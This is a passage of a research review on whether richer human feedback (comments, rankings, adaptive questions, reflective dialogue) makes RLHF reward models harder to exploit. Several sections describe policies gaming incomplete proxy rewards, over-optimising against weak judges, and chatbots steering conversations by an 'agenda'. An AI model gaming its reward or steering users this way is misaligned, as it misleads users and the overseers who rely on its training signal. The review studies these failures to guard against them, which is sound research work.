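One could instead ask people how sure they are. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes testing whether training improves when developers give less weight to choices that raters are unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that is in theory discoverable, which suits computer code better than disputes over values. Confidence also differs from strength of preference. A rater can be certain that one answer has better punctuation and very unsure which of two treatments is safer,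 yet care far more about the treatment.

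## Why might richer feedback make a reward model harder to exploit?

A reward model that ignores something people value does no harm as long as training doesn't reduce that thing. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and its reward model gives credit for explaining a drug's benefits but not its risks. If answers can be any length, leaving out the risks doesn't increase the reward. If answers must be short, every sentence about risks takes the place of one that would earn reward, so training will tend to remove it. The main theoretical argument for richer feedback starts from trade-offs like this one.

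### When an incomplete reward does harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete reward must eventually make a person worse off. In their model, the person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a shared resource limit prevents all of them from being high at once. The person gives a machine a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

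If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the proxy further by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have finished.

This outcome might still suit the person if the omitted attributes matter little. The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which it cannot. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds, for example, if every attribute has diminishing returns, so that the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far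 enough. When it fails, a machine can push at least one incomplete proxy to its maximum while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its total value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Total value is highest when each attribute is 5, which gives 20. A proxy that adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality is highest when each of those is about 7.1, which leaves nothing for the other two and gives a total value of 14.1. In the paper's simulations, the site ended up worse than it started whichever two attributes the proxy included.

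### What one comment can change

In the simpler case of the medicine chatbot, suppose each answer has ten sentences, $x$ about benefits and $y$ about risks. The answer's true value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, but the proxy reward is just $x$.

| Benefits $x$ (proxy reward) | Risks $y$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

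Training first improves the answers, because they started with too little about benefits. After $x = 5$ it makes them worse, and their true value ends well below where it started. The loss is limited here because an answer that says nothing about risks still has some value. If the two terms were logarithms instead of square roots, true value would fall without limit as $y$ approached zero.

Now suppose a reviewer looks at an answer with $x = 5$ and writes, "Don't cut the section on risks any further." If the developer turns this into a rule that $y$ must be at least 5, training stops at the best possible answer.

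The comment helps less if the developer translates it badly. With the proxy $x + 0.9y$, a benefit sentence always earns slightly more than a risk sentence, so the policy still writes only about benefits ($x = 10$). The proxy $\sqrt{x} + 0.5\sqrt{y}$ undervalues risks by half, but it makes each risk sentence matter more when there are fewer of them. It leads to $x = 8$ and a true value of 4.24. Feedback can reveal that an attribute matters, but the reward also needs to reflect roughly how its importance changes as it becomes scarce.

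A reward model could learn the same thing from comparisons, but slowly. An answer with $x = 5$ is worth only 0.02 more than one with $x = 6$, so under the Bradley–Terry model people would prefer it 50.6% of the time. It would take about 31,000 comparisons of that pair for the difference from 50% to exceed twice its standard error. People would prefer $x = 5$ to $x = 10$ in 79% of comparisons. That preference is easy to detect, but only if the comparisons include an answer with $x = 10$, which has already lost all its risk warnings. The reviewer can comment earlier, as long as they notice that the warnings are disappearing.

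Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy so that, at each step, it contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the medicine example, an extra sentence about benefits adds about 0.35 in value at $x = 2$, while one about risks adds 0.18, so rewarding benefits alone is a good choice at first. The two values become equal at $x = 5$, where the person should stop the training.

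They prove that this procedure improves the outcome under several conditions. The machine must lower an attribute omitted from the proxy only when doing so raises one the proxy includes. Without that assumption, the only safe course is to switch the machine off immediately. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not interfere with the person's ability to change the reward.

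The person must also know which attributes matter most at each step, so the theorem supports interaction as a way to fix an incomplete reward, but not mistaken judgements. The theorem is also only an analogy for RLHF, because a learned reward model scores the whole answer instead of a fixed list of attributes. The model may fail to account for risks because it generalises badly or because its training labels are wrong. A reviewer's comment can correct generalisation errors, but not label errors if the reviewer misses the same things as the labellers.

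### One formula for many kinds of feedback

To train on a comment, a developer needs some rule for what the comment implies about the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common rule for many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes with some noise but tends to get right. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options and $r$ the reward the person has in mind, the probability of giving feedback $c$ is

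$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\lambda\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\lambda\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is the output that the feedback $c$ stands for. If $c$ stands for several outputs, the formula uses their average reward. $\lambda$ describes how reliable the person is. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the best option. With two outputs and $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

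Jeon and colleagues wrote about robots and their movements, but the idea carries over to text.

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs | The preferred output |
| Ranking | All possible orders | A series of choices: the best output, then the best of the rest |
| Correction | Every edit they could have made | The edited output |
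| Marked error | Every passage of similar length | The passage with the lowest reward |
| Written statement | Everything they might have written | All the outputs that fit the statement |

The row on marked errors is based on a hypothetical type of feedback in the paper, in which a person picks the best segment of a robot's movement. Choosing one sentence out of 20 could convey up to 4.3 bits, while a pairwise comparison could convey up to 1 bit.

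Written statements show why the set of options matters. If someone tells a robot not to go into the water, the robot could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted that would have asked for it, so the robot should infer that they want something else. The formula leads to this inference because it compares each statement with the ones the person could have made instead.

A statement can also clarify what a comparison leaves open, such as whether a labeller chose a long, friendly answer for its friendliness or its length. Suppose the developer thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The labeller can ask for "friendlier" or "longer" answers, and asks for friendlier ones. If friendly answers are worth 2 units more than long ones to a labeller who values friendliness, and 2 units less to one who values length, the first would make this request with 88% probability and the second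 with 12%. The developer should now be 88% confident that the labeller values friendliness.

The same approach can combine different kinds of feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the true reward, the developer multiplies their probabilities. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a way to do this with neural networks. Each type of feedback has its own probability formula, and developers don't need to weight the types by hand. The paper reports more accurate rewards and more robust policies on a range of reinforcement learning benchmarks.

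### Rankings, and outputs nobody compared

Rankings are a small step beyond comparisons, and their theory is more developed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed what a reward model can learn when people rank $K$ outputs at a time. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output, and that people build a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best output that remains. If outputs A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

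$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$$

Developers can fit the reward model to this formula directly, or they can split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for its model InstructGPT, and treat the pairs as ordinary comparisons. A ranking of 9 outputs gives 36 pairs, which are then counted as separate judgements although they came from a single ranking. Both methods recover the true weights with enough data, but Zhu and colleagues proved that fitting the full ranking is more efficient in large samples. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, it also had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with 9 outputs than with 4.

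Rankings therefore provide more information from each session with a labeller. But they don't record the labeller's reasons, and people can compare only a few things at once. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

A more serious limit is that a reward model can learn only from differences among the outputs people see. Zhu and colleagues proved that the error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons, but their error measure counts only differences present in the data. If no two answers in the dataset differed in how they covered risks, the weight on risks could take any value without increasing this error, so the reward model would look accurate but be useless for deciding whether to mention risks.

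Suppose a thousand labellers compare answers A and B, and A usually wins. Only one labeller compares A with C, whose true reward is 1 unit lower than A's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best fit to the data gives C the highest score the reward model allows, because no other comparison involves C. A policy that picks the top-scoring answer then always picks C, and even a million more comparisons of A and B would not change this.

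Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which more comparisons never eliminate this kind of failure. The learned weights converge, but the policy falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one. A reward model can therefore fit its training data well and still lead to a poor policy, which matters when evaluating any kind of feedback.

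Their solution, pessimism, has the policy choose the output whose score is highest after subtracting an allowance for uncertainty. This rules out C because only one comparison supports it. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as long as the data cover the best option reasonably well. The researchers suggest that penalties for moving away from the starting policy, such as the KL penalty, work for a similar reason. Experiments by Gao and colleagues cast some doubt on this, since the KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve.

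Ranking more outputs doesn't solve the coverage problem if they all come from the same policy and resemble each other. A written statement might do better, because a rule such as "Never suggest doubling a missed dose" applies to every answer that contains this advice, including answers no labeller has seen. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a reward model trained on written feedback to withstand more optimisation than one trained on comparisons. But the model would have to recognise the advice in unfamiliar wording, and none of these theorems guarantees that it will.

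### Six kinds of feedback compared

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broad experimental comparison. They used ten simulated tasks: six in which a body with joints learns to move, one with a robot arm, and three in which a car drives in traffic. Each task has a known true reward, from which a program generated six types of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
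- comparisons
- demonstrations of good behaviour by an expert policy
- corrections, in which the expert improves on a given attempt
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups

For each type of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 examples and then trained policies against it. They measured success by the true reward.

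Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. The two types based on groups of situations generally did best, although demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. With error-free feedback, some types matched the expert policy in three tasks. In other tasks, including the swimmer and a four-legged walker, every type did significantly worse than training on the true reward.

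Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final policy, particularly when the reward model was trained on corrections. The researchers suspect that errors in close cases made the reward model rely more on clearer differences.

The good results for descriptions are weak evidence that written feedback from people would work well. The program sorted all the recorded situations into up to 10,000 groups and gave each group the average true reward of its members. Nobody could write 10,000 statements that precise, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect. The tasks also involved no language models, and the simulated errors were random, not systematic.

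How closely a learned reward matched the true one on held-out data was a weak predictor of how well the resulting policy performed, which supports the theory of Zhu and colleagues. The match was close for the four-legged walker, whose policy was mediocre, and worse for a simulated humanoid, whose policy performed nearly as well as the expert. Accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor substitute for training a policy and measuring its performance.

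Combining feedback types gave mixed results. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type for a simulated running animal, but for a two-legged walker it matched the average single type at best. In a preliminary experiment on the running animal, every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type there, and including them tended to cancel the benefit. Adding more kinds of feedback can therefore make a reward worse if the developer cannot tell which kind to trust. The experiments measured how well the policies performed, but not how much further each reward could be optimised before true performance fell.

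### How richer feedback can backfire

Richer feedback takes longer to give. Suppose a labeller can make 60 comparisons or write 12 critiques an hour, so a budget that pays for 60,000 comparisons pays for only 12,000 critiques. If the achievable gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues propose, cutting $M$ from 60,000 to 12,000 reduces the gain by only about 8%. On that estimate, a critique needs to be only slightly more useful than a comparison to make up for the smaller number. But the estimate ignores how often labellers see rare outputs. If a dangerous kind of answer appears once in 20,000 outputs, labellers would expect to see it six times among 60,000 pairs, but less than once among 12,000 critiques of single answers.

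Richer feedback also depends more on assumptions about the person giving it. To interpret a written critique, the developer has to guess what else the labeller might have written, whereas with a comparison the developer knows exactly which options the labeller saw. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward, and that a machine with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

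For example, suppose one answer in five contains a wrong dose, and a reviewer writes a critique that doesn't mention the dose. If the reward model assumes that reviewers report 90% of such errors, it should lower its estimate of the chance of an error to about 2%. If reviewers really report only 10% of them, the chance is still about 18%. Training could then favour answers with errors that reviewers rarely catch, because the reward model treats a missing complaint as evidence that the dose is right. A bare comparison doesn't support that inference.

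Several kinds of feedback from the same person can also repeat the same mistake. Suppose a confident tone misleads a labeller, whose rating, ranking and comment each favour the wrong answer by odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying these odds as if the three signals were independent gives 27 to 1, although the labeller made only one mistake. The signals can conflict too, as when someone rates a medical answer 9 out of 10 but writes that the dose is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers need to decide how to combine sources that disagree. One option it describes is to use each source for a different purpose, such as one to set the goal and another to set safety limits.

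More detailed feedback also gives a policy new things to exploit. A list of explicit criteria is an obvious target, but a policy can also exploit praise for a useful step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give a little credit for reaching an intermediate goal that is valuable only as a route to the final one. In the paper's main example, the policy earns a large reward $M$ for reaching the final goal but must then wait a very long time before it can earn anything more. If it stays at the intermediate goal, it can earn an average of $M/20$ per step. If the wait lasts 100 steps, reaching the final goal earns only about $M/100$ per step, so the policy never goes there.

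A reviewer could create a reward like this by accident. Suppose they mark a chatbot's clarifying question as the best part of a conversation because it led to a good answer. If the reward model treats the question as valuable in itself, a policy trained to earn reward over a whole conversation may learn to keep asking questions. An overall judgment of the conversation would not have singled out the question for credit.

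## How can a system choose its next question to a person?

Adaptive elicitation uses each answer a person gives to choose the next question. Developers usually decide which outputs people will compare without looking at earlier answers. An adaptive system keeps a list of hypotheses about what the person wants, with a probability for each. It scores candidate questions by how much their answers should reveal about what the person wants, asks the highest-scoring one, updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

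### What a question is worth

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If hypothesis $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and 2 bits when four are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce entropy on average:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, H(\theta \mid y, q)$$

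Here $\theta$ is what the person wants, $q$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. The formula averages over possible answers because the system has to choose a question before the person answers.

For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise the leaflet that came with their medicine. They may want the summary short or detailed, and in plain or technical language, which makes four equally likely hypotheses. Asking "Short or detailed?" leaves two of them whatever the answer, so entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. "Do you want it both short and plain?" is a worse question. A "yes" leaves only one hypothesis but has a 25% chance, while a "no" leaves three hypotheses and 1.58 bits of entropy. The expected entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is only 0.81 bits.

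People also make mistakes. If 10% of answers are wrong, the answer "short" leaves a 10% chance that the person wants a detailed summary, and the information gained from asking "Short or detailed?" drops from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

| Question | Wrong answers | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Short or detailed? | 0% | 1.00 |
| Both short and plain? | 0% | 0.81 |
| Short or detailed? | 10% | 0.53 |
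| Both short and plain? | 10% | 0.41 |
| Short or detailed? (asked a second time) | 10% | 0.21 |
| Plain or technical? (asked after "Short or detailed?") | 10% | 0.53 |

The last two rows show why the system moves on to a new topic instead of checking the answer it just received. The figure for the repeated question is also calculated as if the person's mistakes were independent, but someone who misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer again.

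Expected information gain also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew what the person wanted. An unpredictable answer is therefore not always informative. If two summaries differ by a single synonym, people may choose between them at random, regardless of their preferences. The answer is then as uncertain as it can be, but the system learns nothing about those preferences from it.

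### Letting a language model ask

To use the formula, a system needs a list of hypotheses and the chance of each answer under each one. A simpler approach is to tell a language model to ask informative questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this approach under the name generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and instructed it to ask one of three kinds of question:

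- an invented example for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine
- a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness
- an open-ended question, such as which hobbies the person has and why they enjoy them

The researchers had also tried free conversation, but the model tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task. (They wanted to record people's preferences, whereas some other dialogue systems aim to help people form their views.)

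They recruited 388 people for three tasks, in which the system had to learn which news and magazine articles a person would like to read, when the person thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text the person thought looked like valid email addresses. Each person spent up to five minutes answering questions or, in a comparison group, writing a description of their preferences. For the article task, two further groups labelled real news articles, which the system picked either at random or for variety. Everyone then judged a test set of 16 articles, 28 moral scenarios or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 predicted these judgements from what each person had written.

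The main score measured how much GPT-4's probability for the person's actual judgements rose over the five minutes, and it rewarded speed as well as accuracy. Open-ended questions beat all the alternatives on articles and beat written descriptions on email addresses. On the moral scenarios, they only matched written descriptions.

The win on email addresses was over written descriptions that made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information, possibly by chance. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Of the three kinds of question, only invented examples did significantly better than no information on this task. Open-ended questions also lost their advantage on email addresses when GPT-4o made the predictions from the same transcripts.

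The benefit was partly speed. At the end of the five minutes, the questions still generally did better, but the difference was not always statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that GATE learns quickly and then levels off.

People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no. They also overestimated how well their descriptions covered their preferences. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) report people's ratings of this coverage on a scale from 1 to 7. After people saw the test cases, the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral scenarios. This is a good reason to ask questions, since people who write unaided may not notice what they have left out.

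### Calculating the best question

GPT-4 kept no explicit probabilities in these experiments. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined a language model with the formula for expected information gain. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
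2. The system assumes that each feature adds to or subtracts from an article's appeal by a fixed weight. It generates many random sets of weights, each describing one possible reader. The weights vary more for features that GPT-4 ranked as important.
3. It considers pairs of options, where each option has two of the ten features. There are 45 such options and 990 pairs of them. The system picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
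4. GPT-4 turns that pair into a question in ordinary language and invents an example article for each option.
5. The person chooses, and the system gives more weight to the possible readers who were likely to make that choice. Then it returns to step 3.

The update uses the Bradley–Terry model. If the person chooses option A over option B, the odds that they value A by 1 unit more than B, rather than B by 1 unit more than A, rise by a factor of 2.7.

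Handa and colleagues tested OPEN only on news articles, with about 40 people for each version. After five minutes of questions, people chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. Versions again scored higher if they improved quickly, and the full system scored best.

The statistical model and GPT-4 both contributed to OPEN's performance. The statistical model predicted people's choices better with OPEN's questions than with pairwise questions that GPT-4 had generated on its own. With OPEN's questions, it also predicted those choices better than GPT-4 did. A version without GPT-4's wording, in which people had to work from the lists of features, did much worse.

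But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones, including the pairwise questions that OPEN had chosen by formula. OPEN's full system came out ahead because its statistical model, which cannot process open-ended answers, made better use of the answers it received. So a well-chosen comparison may still reveal less about a person than a good open question.

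OPEN did have an advantage in learning how much each feature mattered. The weights it learned predicted people's choices better than their own rankings of the ten features did. This fits the evidence from GATE that people describe their preferences incompletely. Participants found OPEN's questions about as demanding as the alternatives.

Both studies measured how well a system predicted choices that people had not yet made, and how much effort the questions took. They give some evidence that good questions capture preferences better than unaided writing. But neither study trained a policy on the answers, so they don't test whether a reward built from those answers would withstand more optimisation.

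### Learning which questions to skip

More recent methods try to calculate information gain without OPEN's short list of features. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses the same theory to choose a language model's questions without further training. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) has a language model simulate the answers a person might give, and chooses questions that should reduce the model's uncertainty. This works only if that uncertainty is realistic, so the paper trains and tests the model on predicting answers it has not seen. It applies the method to opinion polls and student tests.

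A system can also ask fewer questions by using the links between preferences. If people who want sources usually want caveats too, one question about sources reveals something about both. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) scores each question by what it reveals about the pattern connecting all of a person's preferences, and compares this with asking about the preference the system is most uncertain about. The system then passes its predictions about the person to a language model, which writes the answer without changing its parameters.

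A question about British or American spelling might yield a full bit of information without helping to predict which medical advice someone would prefer. *VISTA* (2026) therefore chooses survey questions by how much they should reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions. It estimates this from the answers of earlier respondents. It also asks some people more questions than others, depending on how much their answers have revealed, and the experiments compare this with asking everyone the same number.

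Stopping early matters because each question takes the person's time and attention. Li and colleagues express the goal of elicitation as a weighted sum of the person's effort and the system's errors, although GATE does not calculate either. In the leaflet example, a designer who requires each question to yield at least 0.3 bits would ask about length and language once each, then stop.

### Bad questions and missing hypotheses

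The wording of a question can influence the answer. Suppose a chatbot asks, "Would you like reliable sources with that?" Everyone who wants sources says yes, but so do half of those who don't care about them. If the two groups are the same size, a person who says yes has only a 67% chance of wanting sources. A system that takes every answer at face value would conclude that the person wants them and never ask again.

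A model's choice of topic can also distort the result. In one of Li and colleagues' transcripts, the open-source model Mixtral learned that a user liked post-apocalyptic fiction and asked about little else. When the user wanted to talk about running instead, the model asked about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic world. In Handa and colleagues' study, a participant who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how a model's preferences about what to find out affect the course of questioning. It points out that people may value different information than the model does.

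Li and colleagues checked whether a model's questions had changed people's minds. They compared the share of people who said "yes" to each test case after answering the questions with the share among people who had only written a description, and saw no effect. This suggests there were no large, general shifts, but the groups were small. For the moral scenarios, they compared 91 people who had answered questions with 30 who had not, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points on any single scenario. The comparison would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

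The true answer may also be missing from the system's list of hypotheses. Suppose the person with the leaflet mainly wants to know whether they can drink alcohol with their medicine. Two reliable answers about length and language would bring the system's entropy to zero, even though it had missed what mattered most. The system would also calculate zero expected information gain from asking, "Is there anything else you need to know?", because all four of its hypotheses predict the same answer.

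Omitting a feature is a serious weakness if the result is used as a reward. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level. A system that has become certain will not look for omissions. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that OPEN's fixed list of features is a limitation, and suggest adding features during the conversation when the existing ones explain the answers poorly. Open-ended questions can also reveal missing features. People in Li and colleagues' experiments reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, more so for moral scenarios and email addresses than for articles. A cautious designer could reserve a few open questions for finding omissions, regardless of the value the formula assigns them.

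### Choosing which comparisons to label

In RLHF, the same idea can help a developer decide which outputs people should compare. A comparison that includes an answer labellers have rarely seen will usually reveal much more than one between two familiar answers. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original RLHF method of 2017 already chose comparisons in a similar way, by training several reward models and having people compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

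Disagreement between reward models is a better guide to the next question than uncertainty alone. If every model gives answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, the person's label will probably be random. If half the models put the chance at 90% and the other half at 10%, the label gives an average of 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing the next question as an experimental design problem that includes choosing which labeller to ask. It notes that many methods approximate the reward model with a simpler function, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels needed that depends on how hard the particular problem is. Earlier results mostly covered the worst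 case.

Experiments give mixed results on whether selecting questions works better than choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Selection clearly beat random choice with three of them, failed with a fourth, and produced a gain that was not statistically significant with the fifth, the paper's own method. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a clear gain over a random sample of the same size, but its reward models check each step of a piece of reasoning, so they use a different kind of label from a comparison.

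*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) makes the much larger claim that its methods could eventually need 1,000 times less data than RLHF with a fixed dataset. That figure combines the benefit of selecting questions with the benefit of collecting new comparisons throughout training.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers. A reward model estimated the quality of each answer and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection method picked two answers to compare. A large language model judged them in place of people. The researchers then used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to train a policy with direct preference optimisation. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

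| Pair selected | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One answer likely to be good and one likely to be bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Older methods, which look for uncertain comparisons or for the best answers, produced worse policies than random selection. The two new methods, which look for large gaps in quality, produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models improved more slowly with extra data. Random selection was a strong competitor there, and the difference between its score and that of choosing the most uncertain comparisons was within the noise.

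These gains may have little to do with learning what people value. If a system is already 95% sure which answer a person will prefer, the label can provide at most 0.29 bits of information. Such a pair can still be useful for training because it gives the policy a clear contrast to learn from. The method with the best policy score in the experiment (+0.137) asked for no judgements. It always paired a large model's answer with a small model's and assumed the large model's was better, but its reward model scored poorly (+0.100).

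More than half of the policy's advantage over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. Melikidze and colleagues also did not train policies against their reward models, so the results don't show how much optimisation those reward models would withstand.

Even needing far fewer labels might not raise that limit much. If selection made 10,000 comparisons as useful as 60,000, the achievable gain would rise by only about 9% under the law that Aouad and colleagues propose. This estimate is rough because the law assumes that the compared outputs are random draws from the starting model.

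*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selection. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, using new comparisons of each model's own answers throughout training. They selected the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gap in reward. Reward models and language models judged the answers. Selection did not significantly increase how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model, and it made each round take about 20 times as long.

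The two studies may disagree because their answers came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues compared answers from a single model, and those answers probably differed less. Oh and colleagues suspect that a model's own answers already make good training material, so random pairs are enough. But they tested only one selection method. Another experiment, in which people critiqued outputs instead of comparing them, also found no benefit from choosing which outputs to show.

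Oh and colleagues also saw signs of over-optimisation. With a weak reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Active selection did not reliably prevent this, but it helped when the researchers trained one small model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless. With random selection, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy under one judge and 12.4 under another, because some training runs collapsed. With active selection, it lost less than half a point under either judge. The difference was much smaller for the stronger models.

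## What do open conversation and reflection add?

Adaptive questioning works best when people already have preferences for a system to find. On an unfamiliar subject, people often form a view while answering, so how a question is asked helps shape the answer. Psychologists call such a view a constructed preference.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another offers a 10% chance of winning $90, so both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first bet but set a higher price for selling the second. If they had a settled ranking, choosing and pricing would both reveal it. Comparisons and ratings of a chatbot's answers could also disagree because people have no settled ranking of the answers.

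One argument for giving people time to reflect comes from *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), which draws on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article on eliciting values. On Blair and colleagues' reading, people have underlying values but need to think before they can turn them into a preference about something new. A quick click between two answers doesn't give them time to do that. The paper also cites consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them.

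But constructed preference is also a problem for reflection. If a conversation helps to create a preference, there may be no earlier preference to check it against, whereas a doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis can check it against the patient's illness. A conversation can reduce label error, $v - h$, by improving the person's judgement, $h$, but it can also move what they value, $v$, towards whatever the interviewer suggested.

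### A dialogue that becomes a reward model

Blair, Larson and Law built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), which interviews one person about one value and uses the conversation as a reward model. They first described it in a preprint, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024). The 2025 paper reports the same two studies, but the preprint lists the language model as GPT-4 Turbo and the paper lists it as GPT-3.5.

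In the first study, participants taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game. Four agents each own an orchard on a small grid containing apples and garbage. One of them, the blue agent, earns reward for picking apples and can wander into the others' orchards. The dialogue works as follows:

1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes of the game into groups of similar behaviour, then picks the most typical episode from each group.
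2. The participant watches these episodes and explains in a few sentences whether the blue agent behaved respectfully.
3. A language model guesses which features the participant is relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether the agent helped to pick up garbage.
4. The participant responds to these ideas and can go back to judge the first episodes again.
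5. The system finds the new episode it is least sure about and asks the participant to explain that one too.

To choose the episode in the last step, the system compares the probabilities that the language model gives to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful":

$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. This measure is simpler to calculate than expected information gain, but uncertain answers are not always informative.

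The finished reward model is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. It takes a text version of a new episode and outputs a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable word and 0 otherwise.

### What the two studies found

The first study had 21 participants, all from the University of Waterloo. The second had nine, who judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must either stay on course or swerve, with each choice harming different people or animals. After the dialogue, every participant labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 30 of these to train ordinary neural networks for comparison and tested every method on the other 20.

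The main baseline was a language model that was given the participant's explained examples but not the reflective part of the conversation. For respect, the table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on respectful and disrespectful episodes. Guessing would score about 50% in either study.

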